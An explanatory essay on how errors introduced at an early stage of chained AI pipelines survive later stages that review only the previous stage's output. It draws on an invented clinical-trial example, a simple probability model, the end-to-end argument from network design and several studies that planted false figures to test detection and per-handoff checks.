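# Reviewing AI work only against AI-produced inputs: how early errors survive, and what end-to-end verification requires

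## How AI work is chained, and what a reviewer is given to check it against

Companies and researchers increasingly run AI systems in chains. One model takes notes on documents, another calculates from the notes, another turns the calculations into a report, and a human or AI reviewer checks the report before anyone relies on it. Often each participant sees only what the previous one wrote. A reviewer in that position can catch a bad calculation more easily than a false figure introduced at the first step, because every later step may follow correctly from that figure. The errors a reviewer can find depend on the material they receive. Engineers choose that material when they design the chain, often for reasons that have little to do with review.

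### Models, agents and pipelines

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. It learns to do this by training on very large amounts of writing. When it answers, it can draw on what it learned in training and on what is in its context window, the limited stretch of tokens it can take in at once. The window holds its instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents someone has added. To check a figure against a hospital's records, the model needs those records in the window or some way to fetch them.

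Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (LLM is short for large language model). A tool may be a search engine, a file reader or a program that runs code. For example, the model requests a search, the results arrive in its context window, and it uses them to choose its next request. The loop runs until the task is complete or the agent reaches a limit.

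An agent of this kind picks its own next step. In a workflow, ordinary program code fixes the order of the steps, a distinction that comes from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*. The plainest workflow in that guide is prompt chaining, where each call to a model processes the output of the call before it. Plenty of systems mix the two, and for present purposes the difference matters little, since in both cases work can pass through stages. A *stage* is one step of a chained process: one model or agent carries it out, and the next step uses its output. The passing of that output to the next stage is a *handoff*, and the whole series is a staged pipeline. (OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses "handoff" more narrowly in its documentation for developers, for the moment when a specialist agent takes over a conversation, as when a general assistant passes a customer to a refund agent.)

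A common way to chain AI work is to model it on a small research office. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built such a chain to answer questions about company finances. The Researcher extracts exact figures from companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The Analyst computes ratios and year-on-year changes using only the Researcher's output. The Writer turns the analysis into 300 to 500 words of professional prose, and the Reviewer checks that prose for internal consistency without access to the filings.

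Other pipelines divide the work differently. The one in *NumTrace* (2026), also for financial questions, has stages for retrieval, extraction, calculation and synthesis. A new stage need not mean a new model, since a single model handles the reasoning in all four while a separate program runs the searches and evaluates the formulas. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, uses a Planner that proposes an answer, an Executor that works through the task using the plan, and a Critic that reviews or revises the result. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, use a more elaborate pipeline to re-analyse 324 finance papers. Some agents rebuild each paper's data and reproduce its main estimate, while others list the defensible ways of doing the analysis, rate them and run them. No agent checks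 its own work, and a script inspects the files from each step before the next one starts.

### Why engineers split the work, and why summaries travel

The usual argument for splitting work into stages is that a model does better at a small job than at a large one. Anthropic says prompt chaining makes the user wait longer but improves accuracy, because each call has an easier task. Splitting also lets a developer use different models for different stages. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends starting with the most capable model everywhere, then swapping in smaller ones where the results stay acceptable, which saves money and time. Stages can also have separate instructions and permissions, so that the agent that reads confidential files is not the one that sends e-mail.

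A longer chain is not better by default. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to start with one agent whenever they can, and warns that splitting too early creates more prompts, more records to read and more points that need approval, without necessarily improving the work. Token use can also rise. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic: How we built our multi-agent research system*, quotes Anthropic's figures showing that, in its own products at the time, agents used about four times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many as chats.

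Those systems are worth their cost on tasks with too much material for one context window. A lead agent sends out subagents, each with its own window, and they summarize their findings for it. According to Anthropic, a subagent may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The findings are condensed deliberately, because models recall details less accurately as their context grows, and a lead agent with every subagent's raw findings in its window would probably do its own job worse. Reading everything would also be impractical with so many subagents, since Anthropic now advertises a model that can coordinate more than a thousand.

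A single agent on a long task also loses raw material. When its context window fills up, the software can summarize the conversation so far and start again from the summary, which is called compaction. A lighter version deletes only old tool results, such as the text of a file the agent opened earlier. Anthropic's guide justifies this with a question: "why would the agent need to see the raw result again?" The agent may have no further use for the result, but a later reviewer has reason to check the agent's work against it.

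Price is another reason to give a stage a summary instead of the full records. Suppose a medical trial produces 500 patient records of 2,000 tokens each, or a million tokens in total. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so one reading of the records costs $8, and four stages that each read everything would cost $32. Reading a 1,500-token summary costs a little over a cent. Rereading text that the service still holds in a cache costs $0.20 per million tokens. For a single report that a hospital will act on, even the full price is a poor excuse for not reading the records, but the cost matters to a firm that produces thousands of such reports.

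Human reviewers work under similar limits. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a common situation in software companies, where an agent changes code, the automated tests pass, and a person reviews a compact list of the changed lines. That list may leave out the riskiest decisions. In a large organization, neither the agent nor the person inspects the whole system, and reviewers were short of time even before agents began adding to the queue. If the surrounding software did not record the evidence the reviewer needs, the reviewer cannot ask for it.

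Designers sometimes withhold material to make a check more trustworthy. Gao and Xiao bar their agents from reading any published critique or replication of the paper under analysis, and an agent fixes the list of alternative analyses before any agent has run one, so that no agent can pick methods by their results. Both measures withhold knowledge of the answer, but the agent that audits the estimation code still has the data and the agreed rules to compare it with. A reviewer who gets only a finished report lacks that kind of material.

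### An invented example: the trial report

Later sections return to the following invented case. A hospital group plans to treat 20,000 patients with a new procedure and wants to know how many complications to expect. It gives a four-stage pipeline this question and the report of a clinical trial in which 40 of 500 patients, or 8%, had a complication.

The first stage, which extracts the figures, drops a zero and writes "4 of 500 (0.8%)". The analyst stage takes 0.8% of 20,000 and projects 160 cases. The writer stage puts this into prose and calls the complication rare, in the everyday sense. The reviewer multiplies 20,000 by 0.8%, gets 160, which matches the report, and approves it, although the hospital group should expect 1,600 cases.

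| Stage | What reaches it | What it produces | What the trial supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | The trial report | 4 of 500 patients, 0.8% | 40 of 500 patients, 8% |
| Analyst | The extractor's figures | 160 cases among 20,000 | 1,600 cases |
| Writer | The analyst's figures | "Rare" | About one patient in twelve |
| Reviewer | The writer's report | Approval | A report to send back |

The trial report is a *source*, meaning material from outside the chain that the chain's claims are based on. In other chains, the source might be a company filing, a dataset, a cited paper, a measurement, or the user's original request. The extractor's note is not a source, but the analyst stage has to treat it as one because it receives nothing else.

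The reviewer did a *local review*, which means checking a stage's output only against what that stage received. The multiplication was worth doing, and the reviewer got it right. *End-to-end verification* means checking the final output against the sources and the original task. Here, the reviewer would open the trial report, find 40 where the extractor wrote 4, and work forward to 1,600. The reviewer would also ask whether the trial's complication is the one the hospital group asked about. End-to-end verification can still miss errors in the sources. If the trial's staff had miscounted their patients, a reviewer who went back to their report would confirm the miscount.

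The extractor's 4 in the table is a *native error*, a mistake made in the stage where it appears. The analyst's 160 is an *inherited error*, a false result that a valid step produces from a false input. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) introduces the term "accumulation error" for the same thing in mathematical reasoning, where a step is correct in isolation but rests on flawed premises. The writer's "rare" is also an inherited error, although it is a word rather than a number. If the analyst had itself misplaced a decimal point and written 16, that would have been a native error, and the reviewer's multiplication would have exposed it.

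Barrak traces blame to an error's origin, the earliest stage whose mistake remains unrepaired in the final output. Here the origin is the extractor. The analyst and writer stages added no mistakes, and replacing either with a more capable model would still give the hospital group the same 160 if that model received only "4 of 500".

The extractor in the example misread a number, and every other stage did its assigned job on the text it had. No stage intended to deceive, so screening the agents for bad motives would not restore the missing zero. Singh and Pawar likewise distinguish the failures in their financial pipeline from those a malicious agent might cause. Their failures require only agents that follow their instructions in a chain with no means of correcting errors at the handoffs.

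### What the reviewer can see

Singh and Pawar describe sequential pipelines in general as passing along only text, without source documents or metadata about where a figure came from. That describes their own pipeline exactly but is too broad for the field, since designers give reviewers quite different materials.

At a minimum, a reviewer gets only the previous stage's output. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls a pipeline strict when every stage after the first sees only its predecessor's message. A reviewer who sees only that message is a *blind reviewer*. In the trial example, the blind reviewer has a report that contains 0.8%, 20,000 and 160. These numbers are consistent with one another, and a complication rate of 0.8% is not unusual for a medical procedure.

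A designer can instead pass on the whole transcript, but what people call a transcript varies widely in how much it includes. *why cognition does not use multi agent systems* (2025), which presents the view of a company that makes coding agents, argues that details get lost when an agent works only from what another agent told it. Ideally, it argues, every agent should receive the full trace of the work, including the files that earlier agents examined and the answers they got. The "full message history" in Bu and colleagues' pipeline is less complete, containing what the earlier stages wrote but not the problem they were working on.

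In the trial example, the kind of transcript determines whether the reviewer can catch the error. A transcript of messages adds only the line "4 of 500", which lets the reviewer confirm that 4 divided by 500 is 0.8%. A transcript that preserves the table the extractor opened also contains the 40, though the reviewer has to read far enough to find it. If the software has cleared old tool results to save space, only the messages remain.

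Or the reviewer can have the sources, or the original task. A reviewer who sees either is a *grounded reviewer*. Barrak's Critic receives the original question together with both earlier answers, and Bu and colleagues compare a blind inspector with one that sees the original problem. (Later sections take up how much such access helps, and what a provenance record, a record of the inputs, tools and agents behind a claim, can add to it.)

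A reviewer who has the task may still lack the sources needed to check the work. A school-style word problem contains every fact needed to solve it, so a reviewer who has the problem can solve it independently. The hospital group's request doesn't include the complication rate, so a reviewer who sees only the request and the finished report can tell that the report answers the group's question, but not that 160 should be 1,600. To find that out, the reviewer needs the trial report and has to open it.

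Most of the disagreement over how to review chained AI work is about which errors a reviewer can detect from the previous output alone, which require the transcript, and which require the task and the sources.

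## What a check against the previous stage can prove

The reviewer's multiplication in the trial example proved that 160 follows from the numbers in the report. Logicians call an argument valid when true premises would guarantee a true conclusion, and sound when the premises are also true. Local review tests only validity. Passing it at every stage guarantees a true result only if the first stage's output was true. Otherwise the result can be what *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) calls "internally consistent yet fundamentally wrong".

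A false input sometimes leads to a true result by luck. Suppose the extractor wrongly writes 0.8%, and the analyst misplaces a decimal point and projects 1,600 cases. The report contains the right number, but a careful local reviewer would send the report back and ask for 160.

### Tracing an error through its premises

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, by Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, makes these ideas precise for the step-by-step solutions that language models write to mathematics problems. It defines the *premises* of a step as a minimal set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, so removing any premise makes verification impossible. A step is correct if it contains no mistake and all its premises are correct. A step with a mistake of its own, such as a miscalculation or an inference that doesn't follow, is a native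 error, and a valid step with at least one incorrect premise is an accumulation error.

An accumulation error can have a true result. From the false figure "4 of 500", the analyst could validly conclude that fewer than one patient in ten had a complication, which is also true of the real trial. The step is still an accumulation error because its premise is false. Strictly speaking, an inherited error requires a false result.

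The algorithm first has a language model list the premises of each step. This turns the solution from a list into a graph, with a link from each premise to the step that uses it. Next, the model looks for native errors by checking each step's arithmetic in isolation, then checking whether the step follows from its premises, without seeing unrelated steps. Finally, a search follows the links and marks a step as an accumulation error if it passed its own check but has an incorrect premise.

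To test this, Mukherjee and colleagues took problems from four collections: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), Orca-Math and MetaMathQA. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the solutions. The researchers sampled 50 solutions with right answers and 50 with wrong answers from each collection, then used GPT-4o to plant errors in some of those with right answers. Another model, o1-preview, supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and found problems with the premises in four and with the error labels in five.

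Seven models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o families then classified every step twice, once given the whole solution so far and once given the premises they had picked out themselves. The paper's main result is that the premises raised accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. Individual results ranged more widely, from a 5-point loss for the smallest Llama on MATH to a 17-point gain for the largest Qwen on GSM8K.

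Inherited errors account for much of the improvement. The table shows the percentage of steps in the incorrect GSM8K solutions that two of the models classified correctly.

| Model and material in view | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole solution so far | 97% | 61% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 89% | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, whole solution so far | 96% | 48% | 13% |
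| GPT-4o, premises only | 94% | 55% | 45% |

Both models failed to identify about seven in eight accumulation errors, although they were given the whole solution, including the original mistake. With the premise method, the model doesn't have to identify these errors itself, because the search labels the later steps once the model has found the bad one. However, the method also flags more correct steps as errors, especially with Llama. Planted errors were easier to identify than those models had made unprompted, so experiments that plant errors may overstate how well reviewers perform.

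If the model misses the native error, the search has no error to trace, and every valid step that depends on the error passes too. This miss is easier to avoid in mathematics, where the question supplies the facts. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a later tool for diagnosing reasoning errors, numbers the question as step 0 and allows it as a premise. In the trial example, step 0 would be the trial report. If the graph started at the extractor's note instead, a checker would find no incorrect step and would approve the whole chain.

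Researchers disagree about how to label a valid step that rests on a false one. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) calls the correct label ambiguous and drops every step after the first error from its dataset. Data filtered this way can't show whether a reviewer catches inherited errors. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, accepts a valid step that only restates an earlier mistake but rejects one that uses the mistake to advance the reasoning. That rule would reject the analyst's 160 but accept a sentence that only repeats "4 of 500".

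### A four-stage calculation

A simple model shows how much an unchecked first stage can matter. Suppose each of four stages makes a native error 5% of the time, and any error that survives makes the final result wrong. Reviewers catch and fix 90% of the native errors in stages two, three and four, which leaves an error rate of 0.5% in each. Nobody compares stage one's output with its source. The share of wrong results is then

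1 − 0.95 × 0.995³ ≈ 0.064, or 6.4%.

| Checks in place | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| None | 18.5% |
| Stage one only, catching 90% of errors | 14.7% |
| Stages two to four, catching 90% | 6.4% |
| Stages two to four, catching everything | 5.0% |
| All four stages, catching 90% | 2.0% |

Reviewing the later stages removes about two-thirds of the wrong results. But 5 of the remaining 6.4 percentage points come from stage one, and even perfect reviewers of the later stages can't remove them. Checking stage one as well brings the total down to 2.0%. Checking only stage one would be a poor choice, since the other three stages would still make many mistakes.

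Stage one matters so much here because only it reads the source. If stage three also read a document that no reviewer opened, 10.7% of results would be wrong. A research pipeline in which several stages run their own searches may have many places where errors can enter this way.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the stages err independently. It also treats the 5% and 90% rates as constant, although errors can become harder to detect as they pass through later stages. The calculation further assumes that every fix works, that reviewers never reject correct work, and that later stages never repair an earlier mistake or accidentally cancel it. Real chains don't meet all these assumptions. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, uses the same kind of multiplication to show why long chains are fragile, then rejects independence as unrealistic because agents reuse what earlier agents wrote.

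*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether past errors cause new ones. It starts from the same simple model, in which a system that gets each step right with probability p completes t steps without error with probability pᵗ. Its success rate therefore falls to a level s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. The chance of having made no errors drops below one half by the 14th step if accuracy per step is 95%, and by the 69th if it is 99%.

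In one experiment, researchers gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more wrong answers the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, and the length of the record couldn't explain the difference. Larger models were affected too, but thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were largely unaffected. Each model read what appeared to be its own past work, so the effect may differ when a stage reads another agent's report.

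*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measures a similar dependence in models' written reasoning, with an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an incorrect one. This doesn't necessarily make 6.4% too optimistic, because the calculation already counts a result as wrong once an uncorrected error has entered the chain, and further errors don't change the count. The calculation holds if 5% is the error rate of a stage that received correct material. If a developer instead measured 5% as an average over all runs, some of those errors came from chains that had already gone wrong, so the rate on correct material is lower.

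Clustered errors make repair harder, since a reviewer may fix the visible mistake and leave the one that caused it. The calculation suffers more when the reviewer tends to make the same errors as the stage it checks. If the same model extracts a figure and checks the extraction, it may misread the same blurred digit twice, and a 90% catch rate on ordinary errors would be little evidence that it would catch that one.

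The calculation assumes that nobody repairs earlier errors, which makes it too pessimistic for some systems. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a chain as correct only if every step is correct, but makes an exception for reasoning that can go back and revise earlier steps. Agents can make such revisions only if they notice a reason to.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The fault that led to the failure typically entered in the first fifth of the run. In 68 of the runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before the end, but agents acted on it in only seven of those. None of the attempted fixes fully removed the error; usually the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it. The sample excludes runs in which agents repaired an early mistake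 and succeeded, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents recover in general.

### The end-to-end argument

Network engineers faced a similar problem decades ago. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argue that some functions can work completely only with help from the programs at each end of a communication system. Their main example is copying a file from computer A's disk to computer B's. A program at A reads the file, network software splits it into packets, the network carries them, and software at B reassembles the file and writes it to disk. A disk fault, a copying bug, a memory error, a lost packet or a crash can damage the file along the way.

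Even if the engineers added a check to every step, the file-transfer program would still need its own, because a network that never loses a bit can't prevent errors caused by a faulty disk or a bug in the copying program. The program can use a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents that will almost certainly change if the contents change. After the transfer, computer B reads the finished copy back from its disk, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A, which compares it with the original file's checksum. If the two differ, the transfer starts again. With this check in place, a more reliable network reduces the number of retries but doesn't make the final copy more correct.

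Saltzer and colleagues also describe a real failure at MIT, where several local networks were connected by gateways, computers that passed packets from one network to the next. Each hop between gateways had a checksum, and programmers who knew this assumed that the network was reliable. But the checksum covered packets only in transit, not data stored inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The next hop's checksum could confirm only that the damaged data had arrived as sent. An operating system's source files passed through this gateway repeatedly, and some were corrupted. Their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

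The same gap exists on the public internet. In *When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree*, Stone and Partridge analyzed two years of packet traces and found data that failed the communicating computers' checksum, even on links whose own checks should miss only one error in 4 billion. They identified nearly 100 patterns of error.

The MIT gateway resembles the extractor in the trial example because both damage the material before the next check begins, so that check starts from the damaged version. But the two problems need different remedies. A program can compare a copied file with the original bit by bit because they should be identical, whereas a summary is supposed to differ from its source. No checksum can distinguish a faithful summary of a trial report from a misleading one, so someone has to read the summary and the report and decide whether the omissions matter. "4 of 500" can pass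 through every later stage unchanged and still be wrong. Wang and colleagues make the same point about agents' stored records, noting that an integrity check can confirm that an item is undamaged, but whether it is true depends on its origin and meaning.

The final check therefore takes more work for a report than for a file, and its result is less certain. Retrying is also less reliable. A second transfer sends the same file, but a model that repeats an extraction may write a different note or make the same mistake again. The analogy with file transfer is closer for exact figures, because a program can search the trial report for "4 of 500" and detect that it's missing, though it can't determine whether "rare" is a fair description.

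Saltzer and colleagues call the argument a guideline and warn that engineers must identify the ends carefully. In a live telephone call, listeners tolerate a little damaged sound better than delays, and they can ask the speaker to repeat something. Someone playing back a recorded message can't do that, so the recording needs to be more accurate. A written report is more like the recording, especially if the hospital group has no way to question the stages that produced it.

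### A wrong value and a missing value

An unchecked first stage would be less dangerous if later stages tended to catch bad input. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested this by either deleting an intermediate number from a model's step-by-step reasoning or replacing it with a wrong one. The table shows how often the model still reached the correct answer in each condition.

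| Position of the damage | Number deleted | Number corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.6% | 18.6% |
| Middle | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| Late | 97.9% | 34.5% |

The model flagged the corrupted number only 34% of the time, even though it could have checked the number against the problem. A plausible explanation is that the model has to work out a missing value again before it can continue, but can carry on with a wrong one. A stage that sees only the previous stage's output can't work out a missing trial figure, but a blank still gives it a reason to stop. An extractor that leaves a doubtful field empty may therefore do less harm than one that guesses.

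This experiment used only Gemma-4-E2B, a small model in the 2-billion-parameter class, so the percentages may not carry over to the much larger models that companies use. Madiraju found a similar pattern in a broader experiment with four models, which added details to word problems that the problems didn't support. When told that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for a total in dollars, a model answered that the problem gave no financial information. When told instead that Jones sold each item for $3, it calculated $42. Across the four models, the share of answers that flagged the question as unanswerable fell by 8 to 30 percentage points when the unsupported detail could be used in a calculation.

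Madiraju acknowledges that $42 may be a reasonable answer, since the person asking supplied the price and the model had no instructions to distrust it. An analyst stage that receives an extractor's note is in much the same position, unless it is instructed to question the numbers.

The same study found no evidence that this finding extends to reviewers. Madiraju had the four models judge worked solutions, some with a missing step and some with an invented fact, and predicted that they would be more lenient toward the invented facts. The three smaller models showed no clear difference. The largest was more lenient toward missing steps, flagging 5% of those solutions compared with 29% of the ones with an invented fact. Some of that leniency may be reasonable, because the models had to decide whether the answer followed, and a reader can sometimes fill in a missing step.

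### What local review does well

Checking a stage's output against its input is an easy way to catch errors introduced at that stage, because both are often short. Where the rules are exact, an ordinary program can do the check, as with a proof checker or a set of software tests. Catching an error early also avoids running later stages on bad material.

Elina tested a company's own product, a program that compares each handoff with fixed rules and uses no language model. The tests covered six simulated business workflows. In one, an insurance claim was passed along at €1,310 when the contract allowed €810, and the program stopped the chain before the payment stage. Where stops came early, the cost of model calls fell by 17% to 53%. But the insurance check went beyond local review, because its rule came from a contract outside the chain. A false statement that broke none of the encoded rules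 would have passed.

The checks also stopped correct work, and 35 of the 94 stops in the tests were false alarms. When these were counted as failures, the checked workflows scored worse than the unchecked ones in four of the six cases. The four-stage calculation leaves out false alarms, which can cancel the benefit of checking.

Local checks can also help to locate an error they failed to catch, once someone has compared the result with its source. If someone opens the trial report and finds that 160 should be 1,600, they know that the result is wrong but not which stage to fix. If a check has confirmed the analyst's multiplication, they can rule out the analyst and look at the extractor next.

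In long chains, local review also keeps the final check from rejecting too much work. Saltzer and colleagues make this case for networks. If a network drops one message in a hundred, the chance that a whole file arrives intact falls exponentially with the file's length, so some checking along the way saves many retries. Similarly, in a ten-stage chain with the error rates from the four-stage calculation, a perfect final check would send back 40% of the reports if there were no local review. It would send back about 9% if reviewers caught 90% of the native errors in every stage after the first.

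## How an error changes form from stage to stage

The four-stage calculation used a single catch rate, but each stage of a real chain rewrites what it receives. For example, a figure becomes a ratio, which then becomes a phrase in a report. Singh and Pawar tested how much this matters by planting false figures in their pipeline's first-stage output and trying to find them after each stage.

In one example, the error starts with Boeing's cost of goods sold, roughly what the company spends to make its products. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the Researcher reports $71.2 billion. The Analyst uses the false figure to calculate that costs rose by 8.3% in a year. The Writer describes this as "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chain disruptions. The Reviewer has no filing to check this against. It finds the reasoning sound and approves the text.

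Checking gets harder at each step. Anyone with the filing can compare $71.2 billion with a single line. To check the 8.3%, they need the figures for two years and must redo the division. "Headwinds" doesn't correspond to any one number. The remark about supply chains is a new claim that the Analyst's percentage can't support, so if the Writer made it up, the report now contains a native error as well as the inherited ones.

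### The search for 346 planted errors

The questions came from FinanceBench, a collection of questions about company filings, with answers and supporting passages. According to *Auditable Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026), the full collection has 10,231 questions about 40 US companies, and the filings average 143 pages. Singh and Pawar took the 150 questions in the public subset, dropped ten that gave them no numbers to alter, and had a model expand the other 140 into longer analytical tasks.

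GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, played all four roles. After the Researcher finished, a program altered two or three numbers per question, 346 in total. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. The Boeing figure is only 12.8% too high, below the stated range, so it would probably have been harder to spot than most of the planted errors.

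A judge and a matcher checked the text for the errors. The judge, GPT-4o, was told to act as a forensic auditor and find suspicious claims by reasoning alone. The matcher, an ordinary program, compared the numbers in the text with FinanceBench's answers and supporting passages and with the Researcher's unaltered output, allowing differences of up to 1%.

| Output inspected | Judge without sources | Matcher with reference values | At least one of them |
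|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

More than half of the judge's decline came at the first handoff, where the Analyst turned figures into ratios. The Reviewer changed little, and the matcher did slightly better on the Reviewer's output than on the Writer's. In the final reports, neither the judge nor the matcher detected 82 of the 346 errors.

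In Singh and Pawar's results, at least one of the two methods caught 97.7% of the errors at stage one, in the Researcher's output. Neither method caught the other eight or so there, though a few of these turned up later. Another 37 errors were caught by at least one method at stage one but by neither at any later stage, which is the pattern the paper is mainly about. Singh and Pawar conclude that the pipeline made some errors invisible. They also conclude that every error was detectable at stage one, which slightly overstates their results.

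An error that nobody flags may still be in the text, or a later stage may have dropped it. In a later experiment with the same four roles and no checks, 96.8% of the planted numbers were in the Researcher's text, 92.2% in the Analyst's, 65.9% in the Writer's and 60.7% in the final report. The Writer's report is short and leaves out many figures. That experiment used a different model, so the percentages don't transfer exactly, but omission probably explains a good part of the decline in detection, because a judge can't flag a number that is no longer in the report.

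Singh and Pawar also don't report how often the judge flagged correct figures, which matters because a judge that flagged every figure would have scored 100%.

### Why plausible dollar amounts escape

Singh and Pawar tested whether better models would solve the problem by giving four more models the judge's task at stage one, while the errors were still plain numbers.

| Model | All errors found | Dollar amounts | Percentages |
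|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 51.4% | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.5% | 69.6% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.7% | 71.1% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 87.0% | 85.6% | 98.0% |

All four models with results broken down by error type found shifted percentages more often than false dollar amounts. A company of Boeing's size could plausibly spend $63 billion or $71 billion, and a reader without the accounts can't tell which is right. Percentages usually have a narrower plausible range. Adding 10 points to a 4% profit margin more than triples it, and a manufacturer with a 14% margin may look odd beside the rest of the report. The 0.8% complication rate in the trial example is hard to catch because, like the false dollar amounts, it is plausible to a reader without the source data.

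A model may also catch a wrong percentage by checking it against other figures: if a report includes both profit and revenue, the model can recalculate the margin and find that the stated one doesn't match. The experiment didn't separate these contradictions from figures that were merely implausible. Of the 346 errors, 270 were dollar amounts and only 49 were percentages, so the overall scores mostly reflect dollar errors, which are harder to detect.

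Singh and Pawar call the limit on detection structural, meaning that no improvement in the model would remove it. They have a point, because even a very intelligent model can't detect a false number that fits everything else in the text if it has no outside knowledge. But the scores of five models, ranging from 51% to 87%, aren't enough to locate the limit, and stronger models have appeared since. Some of the successes may also come from memory. The filings are public, so a model may have read Boeing's accounts in training, which wouldn't help it with a hospital's unpublished trial. Singh and Pawar also estimate that Qwen would find only 60% to 65% of the errors at stage four, but they projected this from the decline they had already measured and didn't test it.

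### Checks at each handoff

The last experiment compared three versions of the pipeline, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first had no checks, the second had one check on the finished report, and the third had a check, which Singh and Pawar call a gate, at each of the three handoffs. Each check was a program that matched numbers with a tolerance of 2%. When a gate found a false number, it marked the number as refuted and told the next agent to use a corrected figure.

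| Result | No checks | Final check only | Gate at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Correction rate | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates added about 0.9 seconds to each run, and only one of their 266 interventions rejected a correct value. They were better at removing false figures than at getting true ones into the report. In 87 of the 266 cases, the next agent dropped the false number without replacing it. The correction rate was 54.0%, compared with 26.6% for the pipeline without checks.

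Singh and Pawar attribute the lower quality score mainly to these gaps. The evaluator judged internal consistency and had no access to the correct figures, so a consistent report based on a false $71.2 billion figure could score higher than an accurate report with a number missing. They expect the gates to do better on a score that includes factual accuracy, but they haven't built one.

The size of the quality loss is also uncertain. Singh and Pawar put it at 0.51 points, the difference between the gated version and the one with a final check. But the final check couldn't change the report, so that version should have scored about the same as the version with no checks, and the 0.28-point gap between them most likely reflects chance variation between runs. Measured against the unchecked version, the loss is 0.23 points. By the same reasoning, the final check can't have caused the small drop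 in survival from 60.7% to 58.4%.

### Timing and the power to correct

The experiment doesn't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that "When you verify matters more than whether you verify," because the gates differed from the final check in two ways. They ran earlier, and they could send a correction to an agent that still had work to do, whereas the final check could only record what it found. Either difference could explain the 42-point gap in error survival. To separate them, the researchers would have needed a version in which the final check returned the report for revision.

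Such a check would have had many errors to return, since the matcher in the first experiment still found 67.1% of the errors after stage four. That result is hard to reconcile with Singh and Pawar's statement that earlier transformations had "structurally destroyed" the information needed for verification. The filing also remains intact outside the chain, whatever the Writer does. But rewriting can destroy the connection between a sentence and the figure behind it, as when "headwinds" replaces the number a reviewer would have used to find the right line in the filing.

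Evidence from coding suggests that a late check can help when someone acts on it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of checking coding agents. In four of them, a separate model with access to the task and the files examined the finished work and returned its findings to the agent for repair. These four methods raised the average success rate on tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points from a baseline of about 55%. Reminders to the agent to check its own work along the way added at most 3.8 points as system messages and at most 5.4 as user messages.

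In one of these tasks, an agent had to write a search pattern for log entries. It tested its pattern and declared the job done, but the reviewing model found that the pattern missed an entry with the date before the network address. The agent fixed the pattern and passed. In another task, the reviewer confirmed a fault, but the 45-minute limit ran out before the agent had repaired it. The comparison between early reminders and late review doesn't isolate the effect of timing either, because the agent did the checking after the reminders, while a separate model did the late review. These reviewers were also grounded, an advantage the next section examines.

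Sending work back may not fix an error, because an agent that rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) studied models that debated one another or reviewed their own answers to mathematics and science questions. They counted any change of answer as a detection. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, 53% to 94% of the new answers were wrong.

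This is less damaging than it sounds, because by their count fewer than 2% of the changes started from a correct answer. Most of the failures therefore replaced one wrong answer with another. In debates about problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, 84% of GPT-4.1's changes produced a wrong answer, yet its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Those models had to work out the right answer themselves, whereas Singh and Pawar's gates had reference values, and a third of the errors they caught still left a gap in the report.

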